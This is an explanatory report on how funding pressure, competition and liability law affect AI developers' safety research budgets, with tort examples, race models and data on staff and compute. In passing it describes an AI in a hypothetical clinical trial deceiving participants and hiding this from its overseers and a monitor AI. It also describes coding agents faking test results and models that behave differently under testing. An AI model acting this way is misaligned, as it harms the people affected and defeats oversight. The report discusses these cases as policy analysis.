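# How commercial pressure and liability rules affect AI developers' spending on safety research

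## What counts as safety spending, and what liability is

AI developers research how their own systems could go wrong, and they decide for themselves how much of this research to do. The work takes salaries and computing time that could instead go into building a stronger model or serving paying customers. Most of the companies discussed here are frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable general AI models. If one of their systems failed badly, much of the harm would fall on people who are neither the company's shareholders nor its customers.

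That arrangement raises two questions. Do companies cut safety research first when revenue is short, rivals are close or legal duties become more expensive to meet? And would developers spend more on safety if the law made them pay for catastrophic harm instead of restricting AI in general?

On LessWrong, an internet forum with a long history of discussion about AI risk, the user ceselder suspected that safety research would be among the first things AI companies cut if they had less access to venture capital. The user compared AI companies to tobacco companies, which would presumably drop any research into why tobacco causes cancer if they lost their funding. Another view in the thread was that tobacco companies would have an interest in making a harmless cigarette if they could.

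These two positions differ over how much the research earns the company that pays for it. A company loses little by cutting research that mostly benefits others, so that research is easy to cut. Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm one has done, is one way to make the same research earn more, because the company avoids paying for every accident the research prevents. So the second question is partly about how to change the answer to the first.

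### Four kinds of spending

People in and around the industry use "safety" to mean at least four kinds of work, and a company can cut one while expanding another.

In this report, safety research means work to find out how AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. It includes alignment research, which tries to make systems pursue what their developers intend. One example is the search for ways to detect deception by inspecting a model's internal computations as it runs. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review with contributions from more than 100 experts, describes the current methods as neither robust nor reliable, which is why this is still research and not yet a product feature. Requests for safety research usually come from a company's own researchers and any founders or executives who share their worries, and rarely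 from customers.

Safeguards are protective measures on a released product, such as a filter that recognises and blocks requests for help with a nerve agent, or a system that watches accounts for signs of misuse. Demand for them tends to come from product managers and the staff who deal with abuse, backed by business customers who do not want a scandal attached to their own names.

Security spending protects the company's systems against theft and intrusion. The most valuable thing to steal is a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, because anyone who has a copy can run the model. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Anthropic has warned investors that attackers might take jobs at the company under false identities to get its proprietary data. The head of security requests this money, and the finance department has its own reasons to approve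 it.

Compliance is the work of meeting legal duties such as testing, audits and reports, and the compliance cost is what a developer spends on it. California's SB 53, for instance, requires developers to disclose their safety frameworks, which describe how they will manage severe risks, and to report serious incidents. The legal department asks for compliance work, some of which is grouped with voluntary work. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* (2026) puts the company's Frontier Compliance Framework under the same heading as its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary policy on catastrophic risks from its models.

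These categories overlap. A test of whether a model could help a novice make a biological weapon is research while people are still working out how to measure that. Later the developer may use the same test to decide which filters a product needs, and later still a regulator may want the result in a report. Safety research also overlaps with capability research, which is work that makes AI systems more able, faster or cheaper. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model towards the answers they prefer. This makes the model both less harmful and more useful, so an accountant could enter the cost under either heading. The distinctions still matter for the first question, because a company that hires thirty compliance officers and dismisses ten alignment researchers has raised its "safety spending" in the loose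 sense while cutting its safety research.

### Harm to people outside the bargain

Suppose a company sells an image generator for $20 a month, and a subscriber uses it to make a fake nude picture of a classmate. The classmate took no part in the sale, but she suffers the distress and the damage to her reputation, and the price doesn't reflect that harm. Economists call such harm an externality because it falls on people who have no say in the activity that causes it and aren't compensated. Bengio and colleagues give nonconsensual intimate imagery as an example, and they add that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harm is spread over many people, arrives late or is hard to trace to its source.

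Catastrophic risk works the same way on a larger scale. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University who has written extensively on AI liability, told Filan in *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* that a developer whose system destroyed the world would suffer too, but that its own loss would be small compared with the deaths of eight billion people. A developer that weighs only its own loss will therefore accept more risk than it would if it bore the whole loss.

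Anthropic's prospectus helps show which harms can affect a company's own finances. Anthropic filed the prospectus, the document that tells investors what they are buying, in October 2026 as part of its plan to sell shares to the public. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objected that it contains little about the risks to everyone else. A prospectus exists to inform investors, so it covers harm to outsiders mainly where that harm might also hurt the company, for example through a lawsuit or a damaged reputation. In a passage reproduced in Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, Anthropic warned that a serious incident with any frontier AI could damage the whole industry, even if its own models were not involved. One developer's carelessness can therefore be an externality for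 its competitors too.

### One accident under different rules

Tort law, which covers wrongs other than broken contracts, is the branch of law that most often makes companies pay for harm to outsiders. In the United States it is mostly state law, and judges made much of it case by case. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), a primer for members of Congress, lists three purposes: to compensate people for injuries, to deter conduct that may injure them, and to punish those who wrongfully injure others. Deterrence is the purpose relevant to safety budgets.

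Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, describes a hypothetical accident that shows how the rules differ. An AI system runs a clinical trial for a risky new drug. It cannot find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and pressures people into taking part, and it hides this from both the humans in charge and a second AI system assigned to monitor it. The drug then makes the 100 participants very ill. Each suffers harm worth $100,000, for a total of $10 million. For simplicity, we assume that the developer ran the system itself and that the participants sue nobody else.

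Under negligence, a developer is liable only for harm that resulted from a failure to take reasonable care. The participants would have to prove that the developer owed them a duty of care, that it breached the duty, that they suffered an injury of a kind the law recognises, and that the breach caused the injury. To prove causation, they must show that the injury would not have happened without the breach and that the link between the two is direct enough, which usually means that the developer could reasonably have foreseen an injury of that sort. Most of the argument in court would probably concern the breach, such as whether a careful developer would have tested the system for deception before letting it deal with patients, and whether one AI monitor was enough. The developer pays $10 million if it fell short of reasonable care, and otherwise the participants bear the loss.

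Under strict liability, the developer pays the $10 million whether or not it was careful, although the participants must still prove that its system caused their injuries. The best-known example is products liability, under which the seller of a defective product owes damages to people injured by the defect. In those cases, the claimant must prove the defect as well as causation. Courts also apply strict liability to activities they regard as abnormally dangerous, and Weil would put training and deploying advanced AI systems in that category.

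The $10 million is compensatory damages, meant to cover the claimants' loss. Courts can add punitive damages to punish or deter. They reserve these for especially bad conduct, and the claimant must usually show malice or recklessness. If engineers had reported that the system regularly lied and executives had released it anyway to meet a deadline, a jury might add, say, $30 million, and the developer would owe $40 million.

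| Rule | Developer took reasonable care | Developer was careless | Developer was reckless |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Negligence | $0 | $10 million | $40 million |
| Strict liability | $10 million | $10 million | $40 million |

*What the developer owes for the clinical-trial accident. The $10 million follows Weil's example; the $30 million in punitive damages is an invented figure.*

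A liability rule affects a developer's safety budget before any accident has happened, through the damages the developer expects to pay. Suppose a round of tests for deceptive behaviour costs $400,000 and would lower the chance of the accident from 10% to 4%. On average the tests prevent 6% of $10 million, or $600,000 of harm, so they are worth their price to society. The developer saves nothing by running them if there is no liability, but under strict liability it saves the full $600,000 in expected damages, assuming that injured people always sue and win.

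Under negligence, the result depends on what a court would count as reasonable care. If reasonable care includes these tests, a developer that skips them faces a 10% chance of owing $10 million, an expected cost of $1 million. A developer that runs them owes nothing, so the tests easily pay for themselves. But if the tests go beyond what courts expect, a developer that already meets the standard owes nothing either way, so running them saves it no damages. Weil makes the same point about research. In his view, negligence requires only well-established safety practices, whereas strict liability also gives developers a reason to look for new ones.

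All of these sums assume that the developer can pay. A company is judgment-proof to the extent that the damages it could owe exceed what it has. Weil therefore proposes adding punitive damages for near misses, which are events that did limited harm but revealed a risk of far greater harm.

### Where the pressure comes from

"Commercial pressure" on a safety budget can mean a shortage of money, investors' targets or competition. Anthropic's prospectus happens to illustrate all of them.

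A company is short of cash when it cannot cover its bills, however good its prospects. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* highlights a warning that Anthropic could struggle to pay its bills if growth is slower than expected, because many of its infrastructure costs are fixed while its revenue varies with how much customers use its models. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* puts the company's agreements for computing capacity at $475 billion over the next decade, most of which it cannot cancel.

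Investors' expectations can put pressure on even a company with plenty of cash. People who buy shares at a high price expect growth to match, and managers who want to deliver it may prefer projects that raise next year's revenue. The estimates in The New Republic value Anthropic at between $1.5 trillion and $2 trillion, which implies high expectations. The company's legal form affects how far its directors must yield to them. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that the company is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law, so it must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people materially affected by its conduct and against its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

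Bengio and colleagues note that a developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less cautious rival. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) finds that Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement (AI systems that build better AI systems). He also finds that the company will not slow down on its own and wants any slowdown to cover the whole industry. Yet by his count it had $131 billion on hand. New funding would relieve a shortage of cash, but it would not delay a rival's release, and it may speed up the race if rivals raise money too.

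Compliance costs draw on the same budget as safety research, but they come from the law rather than the market.

### Restricting, requiring and charging

Governments can try to reduce risk from AI by restricting AI in general. They could cap the computing power used to train a model, tax AI companies' computing or revenue, or declare a moratorium, which halts some kind of development for a time or until developers meet some condition. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* mentions AI-specific taxes among the things that Anthropic told investors could hurt its business. Such measures reduce the amount of AI activity, and they generally treat careful and careless developers alike.

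Alternatively, governments can require particular safety measures, as SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act do. The AI Act imposes transparency and safety duties on developers of general AI models. Officials or legislators decide in advance what developers must do, and a developer that complies has met its duty even if an accident follows.

Charging developers for harm after it happens lets them choose their own precautions. Liability is the main way to do this, though a tax can have a similar effect if it tracks the harm closely enough. Weil prefers liability for AI but thinks a tax suits climate change, because economists can estimate the damage from a ton of carbon dioxide but nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular emitter. He expects the risk of a given AI training run to be very hard to estimate in advance, while an accident will often be traceable to an identifiable system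 and the people who built and deployed it. Bengio and colleagues are less sure that responsibility will be so easy to trace. They point out that harm can be difficult to link to specific design choices, and that developers, the firms that build applications on their models, and users all share responsibility for it.

Lawmakers can also combine these approaches. Weil suggests a law that would bar developers from deploying a potentially dangerous model until they have liability insurance, or enough capital of their own to stand in for it. The requirement would apply before deployment, but the developer's cost would depend on how much harm the insurer expects.

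## How a company decides what to spend on safety

On LessWrong, ceselder worried that safety research earns an AI company little, and that what it does earn is hard to explain to the people who allocate the money. If investment ran out, the research would be an obvious thing to cut. One participant thought a comparison of AI companies with tobacco companies was too generous, since nobody should expect a tobacco company to study cancer in the first place. Another imagined a harmless cigarette, which would give smokers less reason to quit, but conceded that a company running out of money would put survival first.

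The main reply in the thread was that alignment research already helps sell products. Businesses that buy an AI agent, a system that uses software tools to carry out tasks on its own, want it to follow instructions and keep personal data private. They also want working code, but a coding agent can cheat by writing the expected test results into the program so that the tests pass. Preventing this is alignment research, and it improves the product. The participant who made this argument thought alignment was probably the biggest obstacle to selling agents.

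One objection is that commercial incentives support only some safety research. Interpretability research studies what a model's internal computations are doing. Research on scheming studies how AI systems might hide their aims from their developers so that they can pursue them later. Neither seems likely to make a model more profitable, and the same money could make the model more engaging, more capable or cheaper to run. A counterargument is that developers have already put so much work into performance that further gains are expensive. Alignment research can then be a better investment, especially for companies too small for the largest training runs. Businesses that buy AI agents also don't want ones that scheme.

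How much a company spends on preventing a failure depends largely on whether customers would notice it. They notice quickly when an agent fakes its tests. But a model that would misbehave only once it could do real damage looks like any other model until then, so research on that problem does little to help sell it. The claim that alignment sells is therefore convincing for faults that show up in daily use, but much weaker for research on catastrophic ones.

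### A model of the safety budget

A simple model shows what the disagreement depends on. Both the model and its numbers were made up for this report.

Suppose a company faces some chance each year of a serious accident with its systems. If it spends nothing on safety, the chance is p₀. If it spends s, the chance falls to p₀·e^(−s/k), where k stands for how expensive safety is. Halving the risk costs about 0.69k, and halving it again costs the same amount again. After an accident the company loses R in business and pays L in damages. It chooses s to minimise its total expected cost:

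s + p₀·e^(−s/k) × (R + L)

Another dollar of safety spending is worthwhile as long as it prevents more than a dollar of expected loss. The company stops where the two are equal, which happens at

s* = k·ln(p₀(R + L)/k)

and the risk that remains is k/(R + L). The more the company stands to lose, the less risk it leaves.

A company might start with a 2% annual risk of an accident, with k at $0.5 billion, and stand to lose $50 billion in business but owe no damages. Its first $1 million of safety spending lowers the annual risk by 0.004 percentage points, which reduces its expected loss by $2 million. It stops after spending $0.35 billion, when the annual risk has fallen to 1% and another $1 million would reduce its expected loss by only $1 million. If it would also owe $200 billion in damages, it spends $1.15 billion and the risk falls to 0.2%. With damages of $5 trillion, it spends $2.65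 billion and the risk falls to about 0.01%.

Suppose the accident would do $5 trillion of harm to outsiders. If the company would pay for none of it, its safety spending leaves an expected harm of $50 billion a year. Another $2.3 billion of safety spending would reduce that to about $0.5 billion, but the company has no financial reason to spend it. L counts only what the company would actually pay, and no AI developer has $5 trillion, so the last case assumes that someone has solved this problem.

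With these numbers, the company spends nothing on safety if its total stake is below $25 billion, because even the first dollar would prevent less than a dollar of loss. A start-up with little business to lose and no damages to fear could be in that position while running the same risk as a much larger rival.

The model treats the question of whether alignment sells as a change in the price of safety research. If a dollar of research costs the company λ dollars after counting everything the research brings in or displaces, the budget changes by −k·ln λ. Research that earns back half its cost in extra sales has a λ of 0.5, which adds $0.35 billion to the budget. That doubles the budget of the company that pays no damages. This increase doesn't apply to interpretability research that brings in no sales.

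The price can also be above one, because safety research uses the same chips as the company's other work. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) divides a developer's computing power among capability research, safety research and serving customers, and quotes Anthropic's description of its own computing power as "a single, fungible pool". Anthropic has also said that demand has historically exceeded its capacity. If customers are waiting, an hour of computing on an interpretability experiment costs the company the revenue it would have earned by serving them, as well as the electricity.

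Gan mainly asks whether customers or capability research should give up computing power when a regulator wants more of it to go to safety. The paper compares these options by how much service customers lose. Taking chips from capability research also reduces service, because it delays the day when development is finished and those chips can serve customers instead. In Gan's baseline, customers lose less if the computing power comes from their current services, provided they would get more than 63.5% of the computing power after development ends. Below that level, some should come from capability research too. A company deciding for itself would consider its revenue rather than its customers' welfare, and one short of cash would probably avoid cutting service to paying customers.

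Gan finds that safety work drawing on customers' computing power should come early relative to customer use, because knowledge gained early lowers the danger at every later stage. A company that postpones its safety research loses some of that protection, even if it spends the same total.

### When money runs short

In the model, a fixed compliance cost doesn't change how much a company spends on safety research, as long as the company has enough cash. If audits and reports cost $100 million a year, the company's profits fall, but it pays the same $100 million however much it spends on safety, and its next dollar of safety research prevents as much loss as before.

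Once a company can't pay for everything worth doing, it has to weigh safety research against capability research, so the model must include the value of capability research. We assume logarithmic returns, meaning that every 1% increase in capability spending adds the same amount to the company's value. The last dollar spent on capability is therefore worth more when the company spends less on it.

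A company that has to save money will trim both budgets until the last dollar in each is worth the same. Cutting capability spending by 1% makes its last dollar worth about 1% more. To raise the value of the last safety dollar by the same amount, the company must cut safety spending by 1% of k, or $5 million. This cut is the same size whatever damages the company faces, but it is 1.4% of a $0.35 billion safety budget and only 0.2% of a $2.65 billion one. In general, for each 1% cut in capability spending, the company cuts a safety budget of s by k/s per cent.

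| Damages after an accident | Safety spending | Yearly risk left | Safety cut for each 1% off capability | Safety cut if capability spending halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0.35 billion | 1% | 1.4% | 100% |
| $200 billion | $1.15 billion | 0.2% | 0.4% | 30% |
| $5 trillion | $2.65 billion | 0.01% | 0.2% | 13% |

*Results of the illustrative model. Spending and risk are for a company with enough cash; the last two columns describe what happens when cash runs short.*

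In the model, ceselder's prediction holds for a company with little at stake, which has no safety budget left by the time it has halved its capability spending. The company that would owe $200 billion keeps 70% of its safety budget through the same crisis. Safety becomes the better-protected budget when the total stake passes about $68 billion, which is the $50 billion in lost business plus about $18 billion in damages.

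A compliance cost now matters too, because it uses up cash. If the company that pays no damages has a capability budget of $10 billion and faces a new compliance bill of $105 million, it would cut about $100 million from capability and $5 million from safety. Safety research would lose far less money than capability, but a larger share of its budget.

These percentages depend on the assumption that each halving of the risk costs the same. Safety spending responds differently if each halving costs more than the one before, as in the model of AI suppliers further below. The company in the illustration also knows its own risk, which no real developer does. If its executives believed that the starting risk was 0.5% instead of 2%, and the company had no damages to pay, they would spend nothing. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to tell a test from real use, so dangerous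 capabilities could go undetected before release. Executives who rely on such tests may underestimate the risk. Safety research is one of the few ways to measure that risk, so cutting it can remove the evidence that would have justified a larger budget.

### Rivals

A company with no competitors can spend an extra month on safety and lose only that month's revenue, but if a rival is close behind, it may lose the market. In the model, if every dollar of safety research also leads to a dollar of sales lost through delay, safety research costs twice as much. The company that pays no damages then stops spending on safety, while the one facing $200 billion in damages still spends about $0.8 billion.

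Economists have studied this pressure in models of races. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) summarises an early one, published by Armstrong and colleagues in 2016. Several developers race to build transformative AI, and each chooses a level of safety between zero and one. Less safety means faster progress and a better chance of winning, so each developer has a reason to cut safety, and its cuts encourage the others to do the same. How much they cut depends on enmity, defined as how much worse a developer considers a rival's safe victory than its own. At zero enmity, a developer cares only about whether the winner is safe, so it gains nothing by cutting safety to win.

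*To regulate or not* (2019) models the choice as a series of development steps. Unsafe developers avoid the cost of precautions and move faster than safe ones, but their chance of a setback grows with the share of steps in which they skipped precautions. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) restates a similar two-company game by Domingos and Han. In each round, both companies earn 1.0 if both are safe and 2.0 if both are unsafe. If only one is unsafe, it earns 2.4 and the safe one earns 0.6. A company therefore earns more in each round by being unsafe, whatever the other company does. However, a company that has often been unsafe may lose everything it has won at the end of the game.

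In both of these games, the company that takes the risk bears the loss and there are no outsiders to harm, yet unsafe development is still tempting. If it also harmed outsiders and the companies did not have to pay for that harm, the cost to society would rise, but the companies would have no new reason to be careful.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option, and that participants also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. Attitudes to risk alone did not explain their behaviour. The experimental game left out boards, lawyers and safety staff, so the result is better evidence of the temptation to take risks than of what a company would do. It does suggest that the developer in second place deserves at least as much attention as the leader.

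Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, adds a catastrophe that would destroy every developer's business, whoever caused it. Each developer chooses how much computing power to put into capability research. Going slower gives safety knowledge time to build up, but it may cost the developer the commercial prize. Gan asks how much a month's delay must reduce the danger before a developer will accept it, and derives the threshold

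N·r + κ(N − 1)π

where N is the number of developers, r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how strongly a month's lead improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of what the industry is worth at the end. For three developers, the threshold is 8.3% a month. (The percentage refers to cumulative hazard, the danger added up over time.) Impatience accounts for 0.25 points of it. Another 0.5 comes from the fact that each developer counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds, and the remaining 7.5 come from the contest for the prize. If all three had to follow a common rule, chosen to maximise their joint payoff, the threshold would be 0.25%.

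In Gan's scenario, racing developers get through the most dangerous period in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe, compared with 69 months and 6% under the common rule. These figures are illustrations, not forecasts. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan chose κ so that racing developers would put half their computing power into capability research, a choice that largely determines how big the contest looks. How much of the gap in catastrophe probability is attributed to the contest also depends on which cause is removed first. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap, but if developers are first made to count all of the danger they add, only 39% is left for the contest to explain. The order matters because developers race that fast only when both causes are present.

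Competing firms may choose not to race. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-maximising firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, and once either firm's capabilities get ahead of it, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The firms race when that risk is low, but when it is high, the leader pauses to let safety catch up because it has too much to lose. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is possible, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. Restraint is easier to sustain when firms are patient and harder when they can hide their progress, because a firm can then build up a lead before its rival reacts.

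Fudenberg and Koh model firms that care only about their own lost profits. They note that these firms would find restraint easier if they also bore some of the losses to society, as they would under liability. Liability would not end every race, though, because some of the racing comes from each firm's fear that the other won't stop.

These models explain the speed of development better than they explain research budgets. In Fudenberg and Koh, safety advances at a rate that neither firm controls. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), another model of a two-player race, also takes the rate of safety learning as given and leaves the choice of safety investment to companion work. Gan fixes safety research at 5% of computing power. If developers in Gan's model could choose, they would move computing power from serving customers into safety, because serving customers has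 no value in the final payoff.

Gan tests the effect of forcing every developer to put 25% of its computing power into safety. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 53.6%, but developers also raise capability research from 50% to 75% of their computing power. They go faster because safer development makes speed less dangerous, and this cancels part of the safety gain. Counting safety researchers or the computing power used for safety would not reveal this effect.

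The evidence on real companies is thinner. The first *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al., 2025) cites research showing that firms tend to underinvest in safety in highly competitive markets with high fixed costs, low marginal costs and strong network effects (a product becomes more valuable as more people use it). It gives the example of early commercial airlines, some of which cut corners on safety to keep fares competitive. It found no direct studies of safety investment in the AI market.

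### Suppliers and their customers

Frontier developers sell much of their output to businesses that build products on it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a single provider that supplies several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use its AI in their chatbots. The provider decides how much safety training to do and then negotiates a fee with each agency. The agencies can add their own safety training before they compete for travellers. If a chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency's reputation suffers or the agency pays a fine. The provider suffers nothing directly, but it can charge the agencies more for a safer model because that model is worth more to them.

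The provider may still invest too little, because its fees capture only part of what the agencies gain. Suppose that another $1 million of safety training would save ten agencies $200,000 each, or $2 million in total. The training is worth doing, but if the provider can get only 40% of the saving in higher fees, it recovers just $800,000 of the $1 million it spent. These figures are invented to illustrate Tsoy's mechanism. Together, the agencies would be willing to pay for the training, but each negotiates separately after the provider has invested, so their payments may not cover the cost.

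Competition among the agencies has the opposite effect from a race between developers. Tsoy finds that it generally leads them to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profits, because an agency with a safer chatbot has lower costs and can win business from the others. But tougher competition also reduces profits, and with them the return on safety, so the total level of safety can still fall. The effect of competition on safety therefore depends a good deal on whether safety wins customers or only delays the product.

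Tsoy's results cover everyday failures such as toxic answers and unqualified advice, but not catastrophic risk. The investment in Tsoy's model is mostly extra training data, which is closer to a safeguard than to safety research. The results support the argument on LessWrong that alignment can be profitable, but only for failures that the buyer would notice and have to pay for.

An extension of Tsoy's model makes the provider liable too. New liability for accidents that training can prevent gives the provider and the agencies more reason to invest in safety. Liability for accidents that training cannot prevent weakens that incentive, because it makes the whole business less profitable, so less of it takes place and safety training earns less. If lawmakers only move part of the agencies' existing liability to the provider, safety investment stays the same, because the provider passes the cost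 on in its fees. The illustrative model above leaves out the loss of profitability. It treats the business at stake as fixed, so in that model higher damages can only increase safety spending.

Tsoy's risk curve also bears on whether a company short of cash would cut safety first. In Tsoy's model, the risk of accidents falls as a power of the amount of training data, so each further halving of the risk requires multiplying the data instead of adding a fixed amount. If the illustrative model used a curve like this, the company's response to a cash shortage would depend much less on damages. If doubling safety spending always halved the risk, the company would cut safety by about 0.5% for each 1% it cut from capability, however much it would have to pay in damages. Even a company with little at stake would then protect safety better than capability. Nobody knows which curve describes research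 on scheming. If the curve is exponential, a company might cut a small safety budget to zero, whereas under a power curve it would keep at least a few researchers because the first few reduce risk so much.

### Horizons, mission and staff

Safety research often takes years to reduce risk, and managers may not be willing to wait. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that the pressure on public companies to show investors progress every quarter leaves little room for safety work that takes months or years. In the illustrative model, suppose research paid for today lowers the risk only after five years. A company that discounts future losses by 10% a year and expects to pay no damages would then cut its safety budget from $0.35 billion to $0.11 billion. At 20% a year, it would spend nothing. If it could owe $200 billion in damages, it would still spend about $0.7 billion, even at the 20% rate.

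Founders and executives may also care about people outside the company for their own sake, and even slight concern can raise safety spending substantially when the potential harm is large. If they cared 1% as much about outsiders' losses as about the company's own, they would treat $5 trillion of harm to outsiders as an extra $50 billion loss to the company. That would double the safety budget of a company with no legal liability. The effect lasts only as long as those leaders keep their jobs and their investors tolerate the spending.

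*Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes the decision differently. It assumes a developer will give up only a limited amount of usefulness for safety. Safety can then be improved either by increasing the safety budget, which here includes slower or less capable products as well as money, or by inventing better techniques that provide more safety for the same sacrifice.

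Better techniques can reduce risk even when spending stays the same or falls. If k falls by half in the illustrative model, the company with no damages to pay still spends $0.35 billion but halves its risk. The company facing $200 billion in damages also halves its risk, while cutting its spending from $1.15 billion to $0.75 billion.

One of the two kinds of developer to which Redwood Research applies the trade-off is the "rushed reasonable developer". It fully shares the concerns of people worried about AI risk but is under pressure, perhaps because a less careful competitor is a year behind. It chooses the measures that reduce risk most for a given cost. If its lead grows, it will spend more on safety because further progress is worth less to it. In the illustrative model, it also spends more on safety when a cash shortage ends. Redwood warns that the effect of a larger lead is weaker than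 it sounds, because advances spread between companies and shorten the lead.

Under "limited political will", the developer worries less about the risks than some of the people who have influence over it. The clearest case is a group of valuable employees who could threaten to quit. The company might make concessions up to a certain total cost and let those employees choose the measures. The employees know the work and can check whether the company keeps its word, so the money should go to measures they believe in. In the illustrative model, losing them is a cost of cutting safety research that isn't included in R or L, and it arrives immediately, long before any accident. That cost may protect a research team that has no customers. How well it does so depends on the employees' bargaining position, which is weaker if the company can easily replace them.

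The trade-off stops being a good guide when the pressure comes from people with other priorities. A company facing criticism from employees who have not thought much about the risks will choose the cheapest measures that calm them. An external assessor has to focus on points it can justify to its audience, and legislators have to specify measures in advance and get them past lobbyists. In all these cases the company may spend more on safety without improving it much. Redwood therefore suggests that reformers consider which measures a company can be persuaded to adopt and whether outsiders can verify them. It also favours techniques that work even when the company using them is not sincerely trying to make them work.

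## How much AI companies spend on safety

Nobody outside a real AI company knows its safety budget, which the model in the previous section treats as a known quantity, s. Outsiders have only rough estimates of how much of a company's published research, staff or computing power goes to safety.

A company's accounts might show how much it spends on safety, and Anthropic's plan to sell shares has made its accounts public. According to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*, Anthropic did not disclose in its draft prospectus how much it had spent on safety research, but it did warn that the returns on its safety investments were unclear. Mowshowitz's ten takeaways from the version filed publicly in October 2026 don't include a safety budget, although such a short list could easily leave one out. California's SB 53 requires safety frameworks and incident reports, but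 not budgets.

AI companies' total spending is easier to find than their spending on safety. Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* puts the company's operating expenses for 2025 at $12.65 billion, including $7.33 billion for computing and infrastructure. Anthropic spent another $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. OpenAI's costs for 2025 were $34 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, which cites press reports of the company's audited accounts. OpenAI says in *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* that growth pays for continued investment in "research, infrastructure, and safety", but the sentence gives no amounts.

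### Published research

*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) covers 59 posts from OpenAI's blog between 2016 and 2025, 86 from Anthropic's between 2021 and 2025, and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, which starts in 2023. The author gave each title to one of Google's Gemini models, which estimated how likely the work was to be about safety, capabilities or something else. The author then rounded the safety probability to a yes or no and fitted a curve to the share of each company's publications that were about safety over time.

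OpenAI's share rose, DeepMind's rose slightly and Anthropic's fell. The 90% confidence intervals overlap or nearly overlap, so the results don't support a firm ranking of the three.

DeepMind is especially hard to compare with the others. Adding a paper to an index is a smaller step than putting a post on the front page of a company's website, and DeepMind also publishes a lot of science unrelated to its Gemini models. Both increase its publication total, which makes the safety share look small. The author still thinks DeepMind's share is the closest of the three to how researchers divide their time.

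Anthropic's decline may not reflect a change in its research. Many of its alignment posts appear only on a separate blog, which the count seems to have missed. The author also suggests that the company's product side may have become more vocal.

A bigger problem is that companies publish safety research fairly freely but keep most improvements to their best models secret, so publication counts are better evidence of what companies want to talk about than of what they fund. For example, a company with 100 research projects, 10 of them on safety, might publish eight of the safety projects and 12 of the others, making safety 40% of its publications. If it had the same mix of projects the next year but published eight safety projects and 24 others, perhaps because it had more products to advertise, that share would fall to 25%, even though safety would still be 10% of its projects. Counting publications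 also gives a short post the same weight as the result of two years' work.

### Headcount

Staff numbers reflect safety spending more directly than publication counts do, because companies pay salaries. In a newspaper column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) made a rough estimate of staffing at AI companies and concluded that the people focused on safety might fit on a single transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred people at most. Olson wrote that investment in safety roles looks like a rounding error next to spending on making the systems more powerful.

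Safety's share of a company's research spending depends on whether that spending includes computing power. Suppose that each year a company's 100 capability researchers use $1 billion of computing power, its 20 safety researchers use $20 million, and each researcher costs $1 million. Safety then has 17% of the researchers, 2% of the computing power and 3.5% of the total spending. Someone who wants to praise or criticise the company can choose whichever figure suits them.

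Counting people by team can also mislead. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* reports that OpenAI broke up the team that assessed catastrophic risks from its models and made senior staff on other teams responsible for areas such as biology and cybersecurity. The preparedness team's headcount would drop to zero, but the number of people with some responsibility for these risks might not drop, even if those people spend much less time on the work.

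Headcount is also a weaker measure of the amount of research once AI systems do some of it. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026. Safety teams and capability teams that use many agents can expand their work without hiring anyone.

### Computing power

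In July 2023, OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to its new Superalignment team, to be used over four years. The team was to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI never kept the promise. According to its anonymous sources, the company turned down the team's requests for computing power, and the shortage held back the team's more ambitious ideas. Jan Leike, who had co-led the team, also said publicly after resigning that it had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

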